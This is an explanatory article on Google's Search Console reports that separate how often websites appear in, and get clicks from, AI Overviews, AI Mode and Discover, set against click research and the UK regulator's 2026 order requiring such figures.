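# Google's reports on how often websites appear in its AI search answers

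## AI answers in Google Search and the figures site owners get

Google now tells site owners how often links to their pages appear in AI-written answers in Google Search and in Discover, its mobile feed of articles. The figures come in two reports in Search Console, Google's free tool for site owners. Google announced the reports on 3 June 2026, in *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026), and at first gave them to only some sites. By 31 August all sites worldwide had them, according to a Google note quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Console AI Reports Rolled Out Worldwide*. The reports at first counted only how often links appeared. Google began adding clicks and click-through rates on 1 December, the day Loew (2026) presented the new Search Console figures on Google's blog in *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search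 updates*.

### Where the AI answers appear

An AI Overview is an AI-written summary, with links, on an ordinary Google results page. The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) reports that Google launched the feature in the United States in May 2024. By March 2025 more than a billion people were using it, according to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025). Google shows a summary only where it expects the text to add something to the ordinary results, and guidance it published in 2025 says that AI Overviews "often don't trigger". Among the exceptions listed in Google's March 2025 explainer are highly sensitive or dangerous topics and odd searches on which the web holds little good information, where the company tried to avoid showing summaries. The explainer also says that summaries might not appear for breaking news. The feature can therefore affect a newspaper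 and a gardening site quite differently.

AI Mode is a conversational form of Google Search in which AI writes the whole response and the user can ask follow-up questions. For example, after asking for a comparison of cats and dogs, a user can ask "Which one lives longer?" and get an answer about cats and dogs. AI Mode began in March 2025 as an experiment for paying subscribers and opened to all users in the United States that May. A year later, it had passed one billion monthly users, according to PPC Land. Questions in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional searches, according to Google's figures from March 2026.

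Discover is a scrolling feed of cards on a phone. Google chooses the cards to match the user's interests, without the user having to search. An ordinary card shows a title, a few lines of text and an image from the source page, and tapping the card opens that page. The feed now also includes AI-written items, which Google calls AI Overviews in Discover.

### How a page comes to be linked

An AI answer in Google Search can link to a page only if the page is in Google's index, the store of web pages Google has fetched and catalogued. The page must also be eligible to appear in ordinary results with a snippet, the short extract of text shown with a result. Since 2026, the site's owner must also not have used the opt-out control, a Search Console setting that keeps a site out of the AI features. Google lists these conditions in its guide for site owners. The trade news site Search Engine Land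 pointed out that Google can index a page that meets them and still never link to it in an AI answer.

The guide illustrates the next steps with the question "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". The AI model can turn it into several searches and run them at the same time, which Google calls query fan-out. The searches might cover the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent weeds. The same ranking systems that order the ordinary results then find relevant, up-to-date pages in the index, a step called retrieval. The model writes its response from the information in those pages and includes links to pages that support it. Google calls the whole technique retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding.

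Grounding differs from training. In training, a model learns general patterns from a large amount of text, long before anyone asks it a question, and no single page is the source of a given sentence. Grounding happens at the time of the query and draws on particular pages, which is why Google can link to them. Google says that grounding makes answers more accurate and more current, but it conceded in the March 2025 explainer that AI Mode could sometimes misread a web page or confidently present false information.

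Because of fan-out, the pages that receive a link depend less on the words a person types. A page on preventing weeds could appear under a question about getting rid of them, even if it would not have ranked for the question as typed. Writing a separate page to match every search the model might generate counts as spam under Google's guide when the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI responses. The guide adds that having a large number of pages does not make a site more relevant.

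AI Overviews and AI Mode may also use different models and techniques, so the same question can produce different links in each, and a site that does well in one may be missing from the other. On 6 May, four weeks before the first AI reports, Google vice president Budaraju (2026) announced another round of changes to how both features present links, in the post *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*. Such a redesign could plausibly change how many clicks a site gets, even if the site itself stays the same.

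Google's guide describes retrieval and fan-out for Search, which starts from a question. Discover starts from the user's interests, but web pages play a similar part there. *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, Google's post about the opt-out control, lists AI Overviews in Discover among the features that a site can "appear in and help ground".

### Search Console and its terms

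Publishers, shops and the consultants who advise them use Search Console to see how their pages perform on Google. Its main tool, the overall performance report, covers the past three months unless the user picks other dates. Google's help page for it, *Performance report (Search results)*, suggests using it to look into a sudden fall in traffic, see which searches bring up the site, or find pages that many people see but few open, which may need a better title. The list of searches stops at 1,000, and Google leaves out rare ones to protect searchers' privacy. The report combines data from the AI features with data from ordinary results. The two AI reports of 2026 show the AI part of that data separately.

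A property is a site, or part of a site, that an owner has registered in Search Console. It can be a whole domain such as example.com, a single section such as example.com/blog/, or a separate mobile version such as m.example.com. The figures an owner sees are always for one property, so two people at the same company may see different totals if they are looking at different properties.

Google's *What are impressions, position, and clicks?* defines an impression as a case in which a user "has seen (or potentially seen)" a link to the site. An ordinary result gets an impression when the user opens the page of results that contains it, even if the user never scrolls down to it, so a result on the second page gets one only if the user goes to that page. A card in Discover must come into view on the screen to get an impression, and so must a link in an AI Overview, which may require the user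 to scroll or expand the text. Scrolling away and back does not add another impression. Because Google counts links, a page that helped to ground an answer but received no link in it gets no impression.

A single item in the results can contain several links to the same site, and Google counts its impressions either by property or by page. Google's help page gives the example of an information panel that links to five pages of one site. The panel counts as one impression by property and five by page. Both numbers are correct, and the difference explains why the total above a Search Console chart may not match the sum of the table below it.

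Google counts a click when a user follows a link to a page outside Google. It does not count a click on a link that only starts another Google search, or a second click on the same link after the user comes back.

Click-through rate (CTR) is clicks divided by impressions. Suppose links to a gardening site's page on weeds get 4,000 impressions and 60 clicks in a month, a CTR of 1.5%. If they get 8,000 impressions and 80 clicks the next month, the CTR falls to 1%, even though the page received 20 more visits. Because CTR can fall while readership grows, it is easy to misread without the numbers of clicks and impressions.

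Position is the rank of a link on the results page, with 1 at the top. Google takes the site's highest link for each search and averages those ranks. If a site appears at positions 2, 4 and 6 for one search and at 3, 5 and 9 for another, its average position is 2.5. Google cautions against reading much into the number. Position 11 on a desktop computer, for example, might be the first result on the second page or a prominent panel at the top right of the first. Discover has no positions. In December, *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quoted a help page that lists clicks, impressions and CTR as the metrics for the AI report on Search, but not position.

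Many pages have more than one web address, such as a desktop address and a mobile address for the same article. Google picks the address that it thinks best represents the page, called the canonical URL, and credits nearly all impressions and clicks to it. The other addresses can show zero clicks in Search Console even when the site has its own records of readers arriving through them.

### What a visit is worth

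A site that sells advertising earns money when people open its pages. A subscription newspaper can win paying readers among people who find its articles through search, and an online shop needs a visit before it can make a sale. In its guide, Google promotes its AI features to site owners by suggesting that they may bring visitors who spend more time on a site, subscribe or buy something. All of this requires the reader to leave Google for the site, so an impression is valuable to such a site mainly because, as Google's help page notes, a person has to see a link before clicking on it.

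AI answers strain that arrangement because readers may get what they need from the text around a link without clicking it. Google has argued that sites gain on balance. Google (2025) told site owners that AI Overviews show a wider range of sources and make it easy to click through to them. In its March 2025 explainer, Google described the resulting clicks as "higher quality", meaning that people were more likely to stay longer on the site, but gave no numbers. Many publishers suspect that sites lose on balance, and outside studies have found fewer clicks on results where AI Overviews appear. In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, a newsletter article for publishers, Wilson-Beales (2026) warns that appearing more often in the AI features does not necessarily bring more readers. Both sides could be right about different sites, so owners have good reason to want figures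 for their own.

The figures can also help site owners decide what to publish. Google's guide advises them to study pages with a high CTR for lessons they can apply elsewhere, and to compare periods to see which pages get clicks steadily and which get only a brief spike. A gardening site might find that its weed-killer reviews constantly appear in AI answers but rarely attract visits, while its diary of one neglected lawn attracts them more often. Wilson-Beales says the figures can also help owners decide whether to opt out of the AI features and whether commercial tools that track a site's visibility in AI answers are worth their price.

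Site owners can get part of this information from their own server logs and analytics software, which record visitors who arrive from Google Search. These don't record people who saw a link on Google and did not click it. Google has that number, and an owner who wants to know the click-through rate (CTR) of links in AI answers needs Google to report the figures for those answers separately from other search results.

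## 2024 to May 2026: AI answers counted but not shown separately

Google has counted the links in AI Overviews since it launched the feature in the United States in May 2024. It told site owners at the time that Search Console would include the data but not show them separately, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *The Maddening Adventure Of Tracking AI Overviews In Google Search Console* (2024). Google already did this with featured snippets, which are extracts from a single page, usually shown at the top of the results. In 2016 it let some testers try a filter for featured snippets but never released it.

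Google added AI Mode to the totals in June 2025, again with no way to separate it, as Search Engine Roundtable reported in *Google Search Console Now Counting AI Mode Clicks, Impressions & Positions* (2025). It counted both AI Overviews and AI Mode under the report's "Web" search type, together with ordinary links, but used different rules for position. All the links in an AI Overview share one position. Links in AI Mode mostly have their own positions, which start again from 1 after a follow-up question. The search consultant Glenn Gabe suggested that this would be hard to figure out.

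### How one total can hide the AI part

Suppose a gardening site gets 10,000 impressions and 300 clicks in January, a CTR of 3%. In February it gets 15,000 impressions and 270 clicks, a CTR of 1.8%. AI answers may have shown its links 5,000 times and brought 20 clicks, while its ordinary results lost 50. Or the site may have started to appear on the second page of ordinary results for new searches, gaining the same 5,000 impressions and 20 clicks, while a competitor took 50 clicks from its older pages. The overall performance report would show the same totals in both cases.

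An AI Overview can also reduce a site's clicks without adding impressions. If a page appears both in the overview and as an ordinary result below it, Search Console counts one impression. Google's John Mueller confirmed this in 2026, according to TechWyse's *Google's John Mueller Clarifies How Impressions Are Counted*. A site that already ranked well could therefore see flat impressions and falling clicks, a pattern that less appealing page titles could also produce.

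In 2024 Search Engine Roundtable tried to detect appearances in AI Overviews from their effect on average position. Ziptie, a commercial tracking tool, showed one page in seventh place among the ordinary results and high up in the AI Overview. Because a link in an overview at the top of the page should count as position 1, the page's average position should have improved sharply. Search Console reported an average of about 9, which had recently improved only slightly, and clicks and CTR had not clearly changed. For another page, in fifth place, the average got worse. One possible reason is that the AI link counts only once it comes into view, while the ordinary link counts as soon as the results page opens.

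### Unreliable impressions

By June 2025, site owners were sharing Search Console charts in which clicks fell while impressions held steady or rose, a pattern they called "the great decoupling". Search Engine Roundtable's *The Great Decoupling Of Google Search* (2025) linked it to AI Overviews. That is plausible, because an AI Overview can give a site a new place to appear while giving readers less reason to visit it. But at least two other things distorted the impression counts.

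Until September 2025, adding a short code to a Google search address produced a page with 100 results. Rank trackers, programs that run searches automatically and record where sites appear, relied on these pages, so even a site in 80th place could gain an impression whenever a program loaded one. After Google dropped the code, impressions fell at 87.7% of the 319 properties that the search specialist Tyler Gargula analysed, according to Search Engine Land's *77% of sites lost keyword visibility after Google removed num=100*. The drop suggests that many sites' impression counts had included page loads by programs.

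The other was a fault at Google. In April 2026 the company disclosed on its help page *Data anomalies in Search Console* that it had misreported impressions since 13 May 2025. It fixed the fault on 27 April, after 50 weeks. The fault also affected CTR and average position, but not clicks. Google warned site owners that their impressions might drop after the repair, which implies that the earlier figures were too high, but it did not say by how much. Gabe checked several accounts and saw no change. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Fixed The 50 Week Data Logging Issue* (2026) reports that Mueller confirmed Google will not correct the old data.

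The fault cannot explain a decoupling that began before May 2025, but it makes later CTRs hard to compare with earlier ones. If Google overcounted a site's impressions by 20%, a true CTR of 2% would appear as about 1.7%. Click counts were more reliable for these months, but Google also combined clicks from AI answers and ordinary results into one total.

### What the substitutes could measure

Site owners tried to make up for the missing data with manual tests, commercial trackers, server logs and other methods, which the search marketer Joe Youngblood lists in *Google Has Announced They Will be Adding GenerativeAI Performance Reports*.

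A site owner can test manually by typing in a question and looking for the site in the answer, but this shows only what one person saw on one occasion. In mid-2024 AI Overviews appeared only to logged-in users in the United States, and people who had joined Google's search experiments could get different ones. The owner also has to guess what readers ask, because Search Console leaves out rare searches, and long questions are especially hard to guess.

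A rank tracker repeats such tests for a chosen list of searches. Ziptie, for example, could record whether an AI Overview appeared, which sites it linked to and how that changed over time, but not how many people saw or followed a link. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) notes that Google does not publish its criteria for showing an overview, so a tracker could not predict which searches would produce one.

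The links also change. In *Google AI Overviews Link Placement Makes Search Console Tracking Tricky* (2025), Search Engine Roundtable showed that clicking a link icon in an overview could rearrange the source cards beside it, and that the same search a minute later could bring up different sources. If an overview links to a site in 30% of searches for "lawn weeds", a tracker that checks once a day would find the site on about nine days in a month, and the owner might mistake each change for a gain or loss in visibility. Checking more often would give a better estimate of the 30%, but only for that wording and under the conditions in which the tracker searches.

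Server logs record real visits to a website, including those by the programs that fetch pages for search engines. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, Google uses the same program, Googlebot, for all of Search, including its AI features. Site owners therefore can't tell from a Googlebot visit whether the page later appeared in an AI answer.

### What researchers found about clicks

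Researchers could get around some of these limits by observing people instead of sites. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) is a study from the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation. It analysed the March 2025 browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software on their devices. They made 68,879 distinct Google searches, about 18% of which produced an AI Overview.

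People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session, which the researchers defined as leaving the browser for at least five seconds, after 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without one.

Differences between searches could explain part of the gap. Longer searches and searches phrased as questions produced overviews more often, and people may click less on such searches anyway. Chapekis and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that accounted for each search's length and form and each person's general tendency to click. The gap remained, although it narrowed somewhat for longer searches. The researchers make no causal claim, because searches with and without overviews may differ in ways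 the model did not capture.

The comparison is also uncertain because the researchers retrieved the results pages on 10 and 11 April, after the participants had made their searches, and some overviews had probably appeared, vanished or changed their links by then. Such errors would tend to make the two groups of pages look more alike. The 1% figure could be too low, because the researchers recorded at most three cited sources per overview and missed clicks on any others. It could also be too high, because they counted a visit to a cited page as a click in the overview even if the person had used an ordinary link to the same page. Google dismissed Pew's findings when they first came out in July 2025, citing "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land.

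An experiment can avoid the problem of comparing different searches. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) had 1,065 desktop Chrome users in the United States install an extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the rest used AI Mode for every search. Over 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or were unsure.

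AI Overviews came up in about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the overview made 0.38 clicks per search to outside sites, excluding ads, which was 38% fewer than the 0.61 made by people for whom the extension hid it. On searches that produced no overview, the two groups clicked at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. In a June revision, the researchers put the reduction at 39.8% and the increase in searches without any such clicks at 34.5%.

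The loss occurred almost entirely when the overview was at the top of the page, as most were, and fell mainly on the highest-ranked ordinary results. Overviews lower down had no measurable effect, but Google decides where to place them, so the two groups of searches may have differed in other ways. PPC Land reports that the revised version also breaks the results down by the purpose of the search. Overviews clearly reduced clicks when people were looking for information. The researchers detected no effect when people wanted a particular site or were trying to buy something, but they had fewer searches of those kinds to analyze.

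Agarwal and Sen wrote later in the year that links inside the overviews made up only about 8% of all clicks in the experiment. These links did little to replace the visits that ordinary results lost.

In the AI Mode group, people who kept to the assigned version made 0.36 clicks to outside sites per search, compared with 0.53 among people using Google as usual. Many others in the group uninstalled the extension or found a way around it, so the researchers treat this result as exploratory. The experiment also covered only fairly active internet users on desktop computers, and two weeks may be too short for people to change how often they search.

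Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, measured the effect over a longer period on a single large site, Wikipedia. They used its public records of visits from search engines between December 2023 and December 2024. AI Overviews became standard in the United States in May 2024 but had not yet reached Germany or France, so the researchers compared about 500,000 English articles with their German versions and about 530,000 with their French versions.

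Visits to the average English Wikipedia article fell by 15.7% after April 2024, while visits to its German counterpart fell by 10.8%. The English article therefore lost about 5.5% of its visits relative to the German one (84.3% ÷ 89.2% ≈ 94.5%), a loss the researchers attribute to AI Overviews. The comparison with French articles gives a loss of 4.8%. Without these comparisons, the loss would have looked about three times as large. The researchers estimate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million visits a month.

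This does not contradict the 38% in the experiment. That figure covers only searches on which an overview appeared, while the Wikipedia figure averages over all visits from search engines. Also, only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. Across all searches in the experiment, the loss works out to roughly 16%, because more than half produced no overview. Wikipedia may also be unusual because AI answers cite it often. The main weakness of the comparison, as Agarwal and Sen point out, is that something else could have affected English readers at the same time.

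Other causes also matter for publishers as a whole. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) includes data on large news sites after May 2024, when both search visits and direct visits fell. AI Overviews cannot easily explain the loss of direct visits. People have also moved some questions to chatbots, a shift that UCLA Anderson Review connects with fewer web searches. Its examples include Business Insider, whose search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. AI Overviews did not exist for the first two of those three years.

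Companies that sell search software have published larger estimates. In *New Research*, for instance, Ahrefs estimated a 58% loss of clicks. It used Search Console data to compare the CTRs of 150,000 search terms with AI Overviews and 150,000 without them, in December 2023 and December 2025. December 2025 falls within the 50 weeks of faulty impressions. If the fault inflated impressions equally for both groups, its effect would largely cancel out, but Google has not published enough about the fault for anyone to check.

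### Google's answer in August 2025

At the end of June 2025, publishers complained to the European Commission and to the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, about lost traffic. Five weeks later, Google's head of search wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025) that the total number of clicks from Google's unpaid results to websites had been "relatively stable year-over-year". Reid added that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning clicks after which the user does not quickly go back. She blamed reports of dramatic declines on flawed methods, isolated examples or losses that came before the AI features.

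Reid published no figures for clicks or searches, no breakdown by country or type of site, and no separate data for AI Overviews. Search Engine Roundtable objected that Google had compared against the previous year, when AI Overviews had already launched in the United States. A comparison with 2023 would have been a better measure of their effect.

Her claim about the total could still be true if people clicked less per search but searched more often. The experiment found a loss of roughly 16% of clicks per search, so the number of searches would have to rise by about 19% to make up for it. Reid wrote that people were searching more, but not how much more. Agarwal and Sen found that hiding the overviews made no difference to how often people searched, at least within two weeks.

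The claim about click quality has less support. If AI Overviews mostly removed clicks that people would have regretted, the remaining clicks should have been better than those of people who saw no overviews. Agarwal and Sen found no meaningful difference between the two groups in how often people used the back button, how often they left within ten seconds or how long they stayed. The back-button measure is close to Reid's definition of quality. Average quality across Google could still have risen for other reasons, but only Google has the data to show it.

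Reid conceded that some sites were losing traffic while others, especially those with forums, videos and first-hand reviews, were gaining it. Search specialists quoted by Press Gazette argued that any overall stability mostly benefited large platforms such as Reddit and Google's own YouTube. A study by Zhang and colleagues, cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, gives some support for such a shift, as it found that comments on Reddit increased after exposure to AI Overviews. A stable total would not help a small publisher that was losing traffic, and the publisher could not tell from the combined figures in Search Console how much AI answers had contributed to the loss.

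### Microsoft's count of citations

Microsoft gave site owners separate AI figures before Google did. In February 2026 it opened a report called AI Performance to users of Bing Webmaster Tools, its counterpart to Search Console. The report combines figures for the Copilot assistant, AI summaries in Bing, and some partners' products in one total.

The main figure is the number of citations, which Microsoft's *Introducing AI Performance in Bing Webmaster Tools Public Preview* defines as how many times AI answers displayed a site's content as a source. Site owners can see the number of citations for each page and the average number of different pages cited per day. They cannot see where in an answer a citation appeared.

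Google counts an impression in an AI Overview only if the link comes into view. Microsoft's definition of a citation has no such condition, so a source at the bottom of a long answer may count even if the user never scrolls that far. Comparing a site's citations on Bing with its impressions on Google would therefore be a poor way to tell which company's AI shows the site to more people.

Microsoft also lists "grounding queries", the phrases its AI used to find the pages it cited. Google's totals don't show site owners this step. But Microsoft lists only a sample of the phrases, and they are not the user's full question. For example, someone might describe a neglected lawn in three sentences, while the site owner sees only "prevent lawn weeds".

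The marketing agency Search Influence looked up its own figures soon after the launch. Scott (2026), in *Inside Bing's New AI Performance Report*, counted 19,717 Copilot citations to 86 pages over 91 days. One page received about 13,600 of them, or 69%. Knowing which page could help the agency decide what to keep up to date. Microsoft left out clicks, so the report could not show how many readers the citations had brought.

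## October 2025 to June 2026: Britain orders separate figures

On 3 June 2026, the day Google announced the first AI reports, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered the company to give site owners separate figures for its AI answers. The order is called the publisher conduct requirement, and the CMA counts anyone who puts content on the web as a publisher, so a gardening blog has the same rights under the order as a national newspaper.

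### The power behind the order

Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can write rules for a single company without proving that the company broke competition law. It must first designate the company as having "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity, meaning that the company has substantial and entrenched market power there and a strategically significant position. The status does not imply wrongdoing, as the CMA noted in its press release on the order.

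The CMA opened its investigation of Google's search business in January 2025 and designated the company on 10 October. It found that Google handles more than 90% of general searches in the United Kingdom, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today* (2026). The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, but not Google's Gemini chatbot.

Designation only allows the CMA to impose rules, which the Act calls conduct requirements. Before imposing one, the CMA must consult the public and show that the rule is proportionate. The rule must serve fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency, and it must belong to one of the types listed in the Act. One type obliges a company to give users of its service clear, relevant, accurate and accessible information. The Act's definition of a user includes site owners, because they interact with Google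 Search, so this type of rule is the legal basis for making Google give them statistics. If Google does not comply, it risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Muckle LLP.

### From proposal to order

The CMA published a draft of the rule on 28 January 2026. The accompanying *Consultation* (2026) argued that site owners have no realistic choice but to let Google read their pages. Data from 13 news and press publishers showed that Google Search and Discover supplied 37% of their online referrals, more than all other outside sources combined. Yet the publishers could not see how often their pages appeared in AI Overviews, and Google's terms of service forbid running automated searches to find out.

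The CMA also obtained the results of a randomised experiment inside Google. On searches that would normally produce an AI Overview, showing the overview reduced clicks to publishers' sites compared with hiding it. The CMA withheld the size of the reduction from the published document as confidential, so outsiders cannot compare it with the 38% reduction that Agarwal and Sen found. The experiment shows that Google could measure an effect that site owners had been trying to estimate from combined totals.

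The CMA wanted separate figures to help site owners decide whether to let Google use their pages in AI answers, and to show which pages attract readers from those answers. It limited the duty to AI features within Google Search. Outside search, it expected competition from other AI companies to push Google into providing suitable information.

In its *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026), submitted on 25 February, Google denied that its recent changes to search had harmed publishers, but accepted that a new way to opt out of the AI features could be useful to them. It objected to a broad duty to disclose how its AI services work and to rules on how it credits sources. On 18 March, Google (2026) announced that it was developing the opt-out, but did not mention separate figures.

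The CMA spoke with Google and publishers before it imposed the final rule on 3 June. It explained its reasons in *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). The data duties take effect on 3 December 2026, and the order runs until 10 October 2030.

### What Google has to report

The CMA's *Publisher CR Notice* requires Google to give publishers "clear and detailed metrics on user engagement" with their content in its AI search features. This is the only binding sentence on data, and it does not mention clicks or impressions.

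The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, a companion document, sets out what the regulator expects. Google should report impressions, clicks and click-through rate for each publisher. It should separate these figures completely from those for ordinary results and other parts of Search, and provide them on a widely accessible platform "such as Google Search Console". It should also give publishers an easy way to identify visits that come from AI answers.

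Google can depart from the notes if it can show the CMA that its approach still meets the order's terms, but it must report to the CMA how far it has followed them. SCiDA, an academic project on digital competition, reported a concern, raised at the CMA's meetings with interested parties, that Google might interpret vague requirements in ways that limit their effect. The word "detailed" leaves some room for that. Google would find it hard to defend a report without clicks as a measure of user engagement, but it could argue more easily about how many searches or countries a report needs to list.

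The notes also leave the counting rules largely to Google. The CMA describes an impression as the display of a publisher's content in an AI feature in response to a search. It does not specify whether a link must come into view to count, or how to count two links to the same site in one answer. Two reports could both follow the notes and give the same site quite different totals.

Under a separate attribution duty, Google must take reasonable steps to credit content clearly and accurately in AI answers and give users a clear way to reach it. It may take account of the user's experience, the look of the page and the variety of sources. It must also explain publicly how it meets this duty and how it checks the factual accuracy of its answers.

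Many publishers wanted a stronger rule, such as a requirement for "prominent" credit. The January draft had come closer to this, with guidance that Google should credit any source that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google objected that it is hard to tell which sources do, and that it might have to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable ones. The CMA accepted that the phrase was ambiguous and the task technically difficult, and removed the phrase. Its removal also affects the data, because a page that Google uses without linking to it gets no impression, and the site owner gets no other count of such uses under the order.

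### Should AI Overviews and AI Mode have separate figures?

The most common request about data in the consultation was for separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. The CMA lists 16 responses that made it, including those from the BBC, the Financial Times and the travel companies Skyscanner and Trainline. Some argued that people use the two features differently and that the features send different numbers of readers to other sites. Separate figures would let a publisher adapt its articles or its business to each feature. Guardian Media Group told the CMA that control "can only be meaningful if publishers have granular data".

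The two CTRs probably differ, since only AI Overviews share the page with ordinary results that the user can click instead. That does not prove that a publisher would act differently if it knew both, and the CMA asked for evidence on that point in January.

Google gave several reasons for reporting one total. Early in the process, it argued that separate figures would become outdated as the features changed, and that it had never reported ordinary search features this way. The first reason is more serious, because a publisher could not compare two years of AI Mode data if AI Mode had become something else in between. But a combined total has the same problem when the features inside it change. The second reason doesn't show that Google's past practice serves site owners well.

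Google later told the CMA that AI Overviews and AI Mode were becoming a single experience. A user can start with an overview and continue in AI Mode without repeating the question. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, questioned whether AI Overviews would remain distinct from other search results.

Such movement can distort separate CTRs. If someone sees a link in an overview, continues to AI Mode and clicks a link to the same page there, the overview gets an impression without a click, and AI Mode gets the click. The overview may have helped to produce the visit but would look less effective. Google can still tell where each click happened. Since 2025 it has used different rules for position in the two features, which requires it to know which one it is counting. The merging of the features therefore makes separate figures harder to interpret but does not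 prevent Google from producing them.

Google's other argument was that separate figures would be too volatile to compare over time. The CMA redacted the cause of the volatility from the published decision, so outsiders cannot judge how large the problem is. An invented example shows how both sides could be right. Suppose AI Overviews show links to a gardening site 9,000 times in March and bring 90 clicks, a CTR of 1%. AI Mode shows them 1,000 times and brings 40 clicks, a CTR of 4%. In April Google sends more searches to AI Mode, so AI Overviews show the links 6,000 times and bring 60 clicks, while AI Mode shows them 4,000 times and brings 160 clicks.

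The separate impression counts have changed sharply, as Google warned, but the total is still 10,000. The combined CTR has risen from 1.3% to 2.2%, even though readers clicked at the same rate as before in each feature. The site owner might credit a new headline style for an improvement that came entirely from Google's change. In this case, combining the figures makes impressions more stable but CTR more misleading.

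For a small site, separate figures could also be too low to be useful. If AI answers bring it 12 clicks a month, a rise from three to six in AI Mode may be due to chance. The owner could look at a longer period, and Google could offer the total alongside the separate figures. Volatility is a stronger reason to keep a combined total than to withhold the separate figures.

The CMA nevertheless accepted combined figures because it had not seen a convincing case that the order needed more detailed data to work. Accepting them is easier to defend for the first of the order's two purposes. The CMA had also decided against requiring separate opt-outs for AI Overviews and AI Mode, partly because too many settings could confuse publishers. A site owner who has to accept or refuse both features together can reasonably start from their combined results. The combined figures are less useful for the second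 purpose, learning what attracts readers, as the example shows. The CMA had also asked publishers to show the practical benefit of more detailed data, which was difficult because only Google had the data.

Some publishers also wanted to know how often and why Google fetched their pages, or which kinds of searches produced AI answers that used their content. An anonymous response, *Publisher Conduct Requirements*, contrasted the limited data on unpaid results with the detailed, almost immediate data that Google gives advertisers. The CMA kept the level of detail it had proposed in January.

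### Who should judge the quality of a click?

Google had been arguing since 2025 that AI Overviews send sites more valuable visits, which could make up for sending fewer of them. Publishers told the CMA that they had no reliable way to check this. The CMA took the question seriously because publishers need to know what these visits are worth when deciding whether to stay in AI answers. In January it suggested that Google could either provide a measure of the visits' quality or label visits from AI answers so that publishers could judge them for themselves.

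Google replied that most publishers could already assess their visits by combining Search Console with their own analytics software, so they had no clear need for another measure. It added that requiring it to reveal its methods would be unfair when its competitors didn't have to.

The first argument fails for this period because neither source reliably separated the visits, so combining the two could not separate them either. The CMA also concluded that the existing information was not enough.

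The CMA gave more weight to Google's concern about revealing its methods, and chose labels. Google has to label each visit to show whether it came from an AI feature or from another part of Search. Publishers can then use their own software to see what those readers do. The CMA expected publishers to trust their own assessments more than a score from Google, and thought labels would be less of a burden on the company.

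Labels also work better for different kinds of sites. A newspaper may care about subscriptions and a shop about sales, while a charity may be satisfied if a reader finds a phone number and leaves after ten seconds. With a single score, that short visit would have to count as either good or bad for every site.

Suppose a newspaper gets 1,000 labelled visits from AI answers, which lead to 10 subscriptions, and 20,000 visits from ordinary results, which lead to 100. The AI visits are twice as likely to lead to a subscription (1% against 0.5%), so Google's claim about quality would be true for this newspaper. But if AI answers also took away 4,000 ordinary visits, the newspaper would have lost about 20 subscriptions and gained 10. Labels would let it compare the two subscription rates but not count the lost visits, because those readers never reached the site.

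Publishers can also compare the number of labelled visits with the clicks Google reports. The two will not match exactly, because Google and analytics programs count differently, but a large gap would be a reason to investigate. Publishers have no similar way to check impressions, which happen on Google's own pages.

Some respondents wanted more, including labels for each AI feature, measures of how deeply readers engaged, and a way to tell people from bots. The CMA required Google only to separate AI features from the rest of Search in its figures.

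### Payment and market power

The order does not make Google pay for the content it uses. Some respondents argued that AI Overviews are so prominent that publishers would not dare to opt out, so the right to do so would do little to strengthen their bargaining position. DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, and the consumer group Which? were among those that wanted the CMA to speed up its work on fair terms.

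In January, the CMA planned to wait 12 months before deciding whether to act on terms for publishers (*Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK*, 2026). By June it was prepared to move sooner if necessary, after Google announced further AI changes to Search in May. The CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, told a House of Lords committee in a letter on 13 July that this could include "work on payment for content if needed". The CMA plans to watch publishers' traffic and their deals with Google, but it has not said what result would lead it to intervene.

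The figures could help a publisher negotiate by showing how many readers it gets in return for its content. They do not show what Google gains from the content, such as advertising revenue or users who stay with its search engine. A publisher needs some idea of both to know whether an offer is fair.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, an American research institute, made a broader criticism in *KGI Public Comment CMA Google SMS Proposed Conduct Requirements* (2026). It argued that the CMA's proposals as a whole did not address the underlying causes of Google's market power. The CMA had already conceded that the publisher rule would not solve all of publishers' problems, but called it an important precondition for negotiating reasonable terms. Later in June the CMA also imposed rules on fair ranking and on users' ability to transfer their search data, but these do not fully answer the institute's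 criticism, which covered them too. Better statistics can show a publisher how much it depends on Google, but they do not create alternatives to it.

### Why the reports are not limited to Britain

The order applies only to AI answers shown to people in the United Kingdom, but it covers publishers based anywhere. A Spanish recipe site, for example, is entitled to figures on its British readers. Google's reports go further than the order requires, as they reached sites worldwide and also cover searches made outside Britain.

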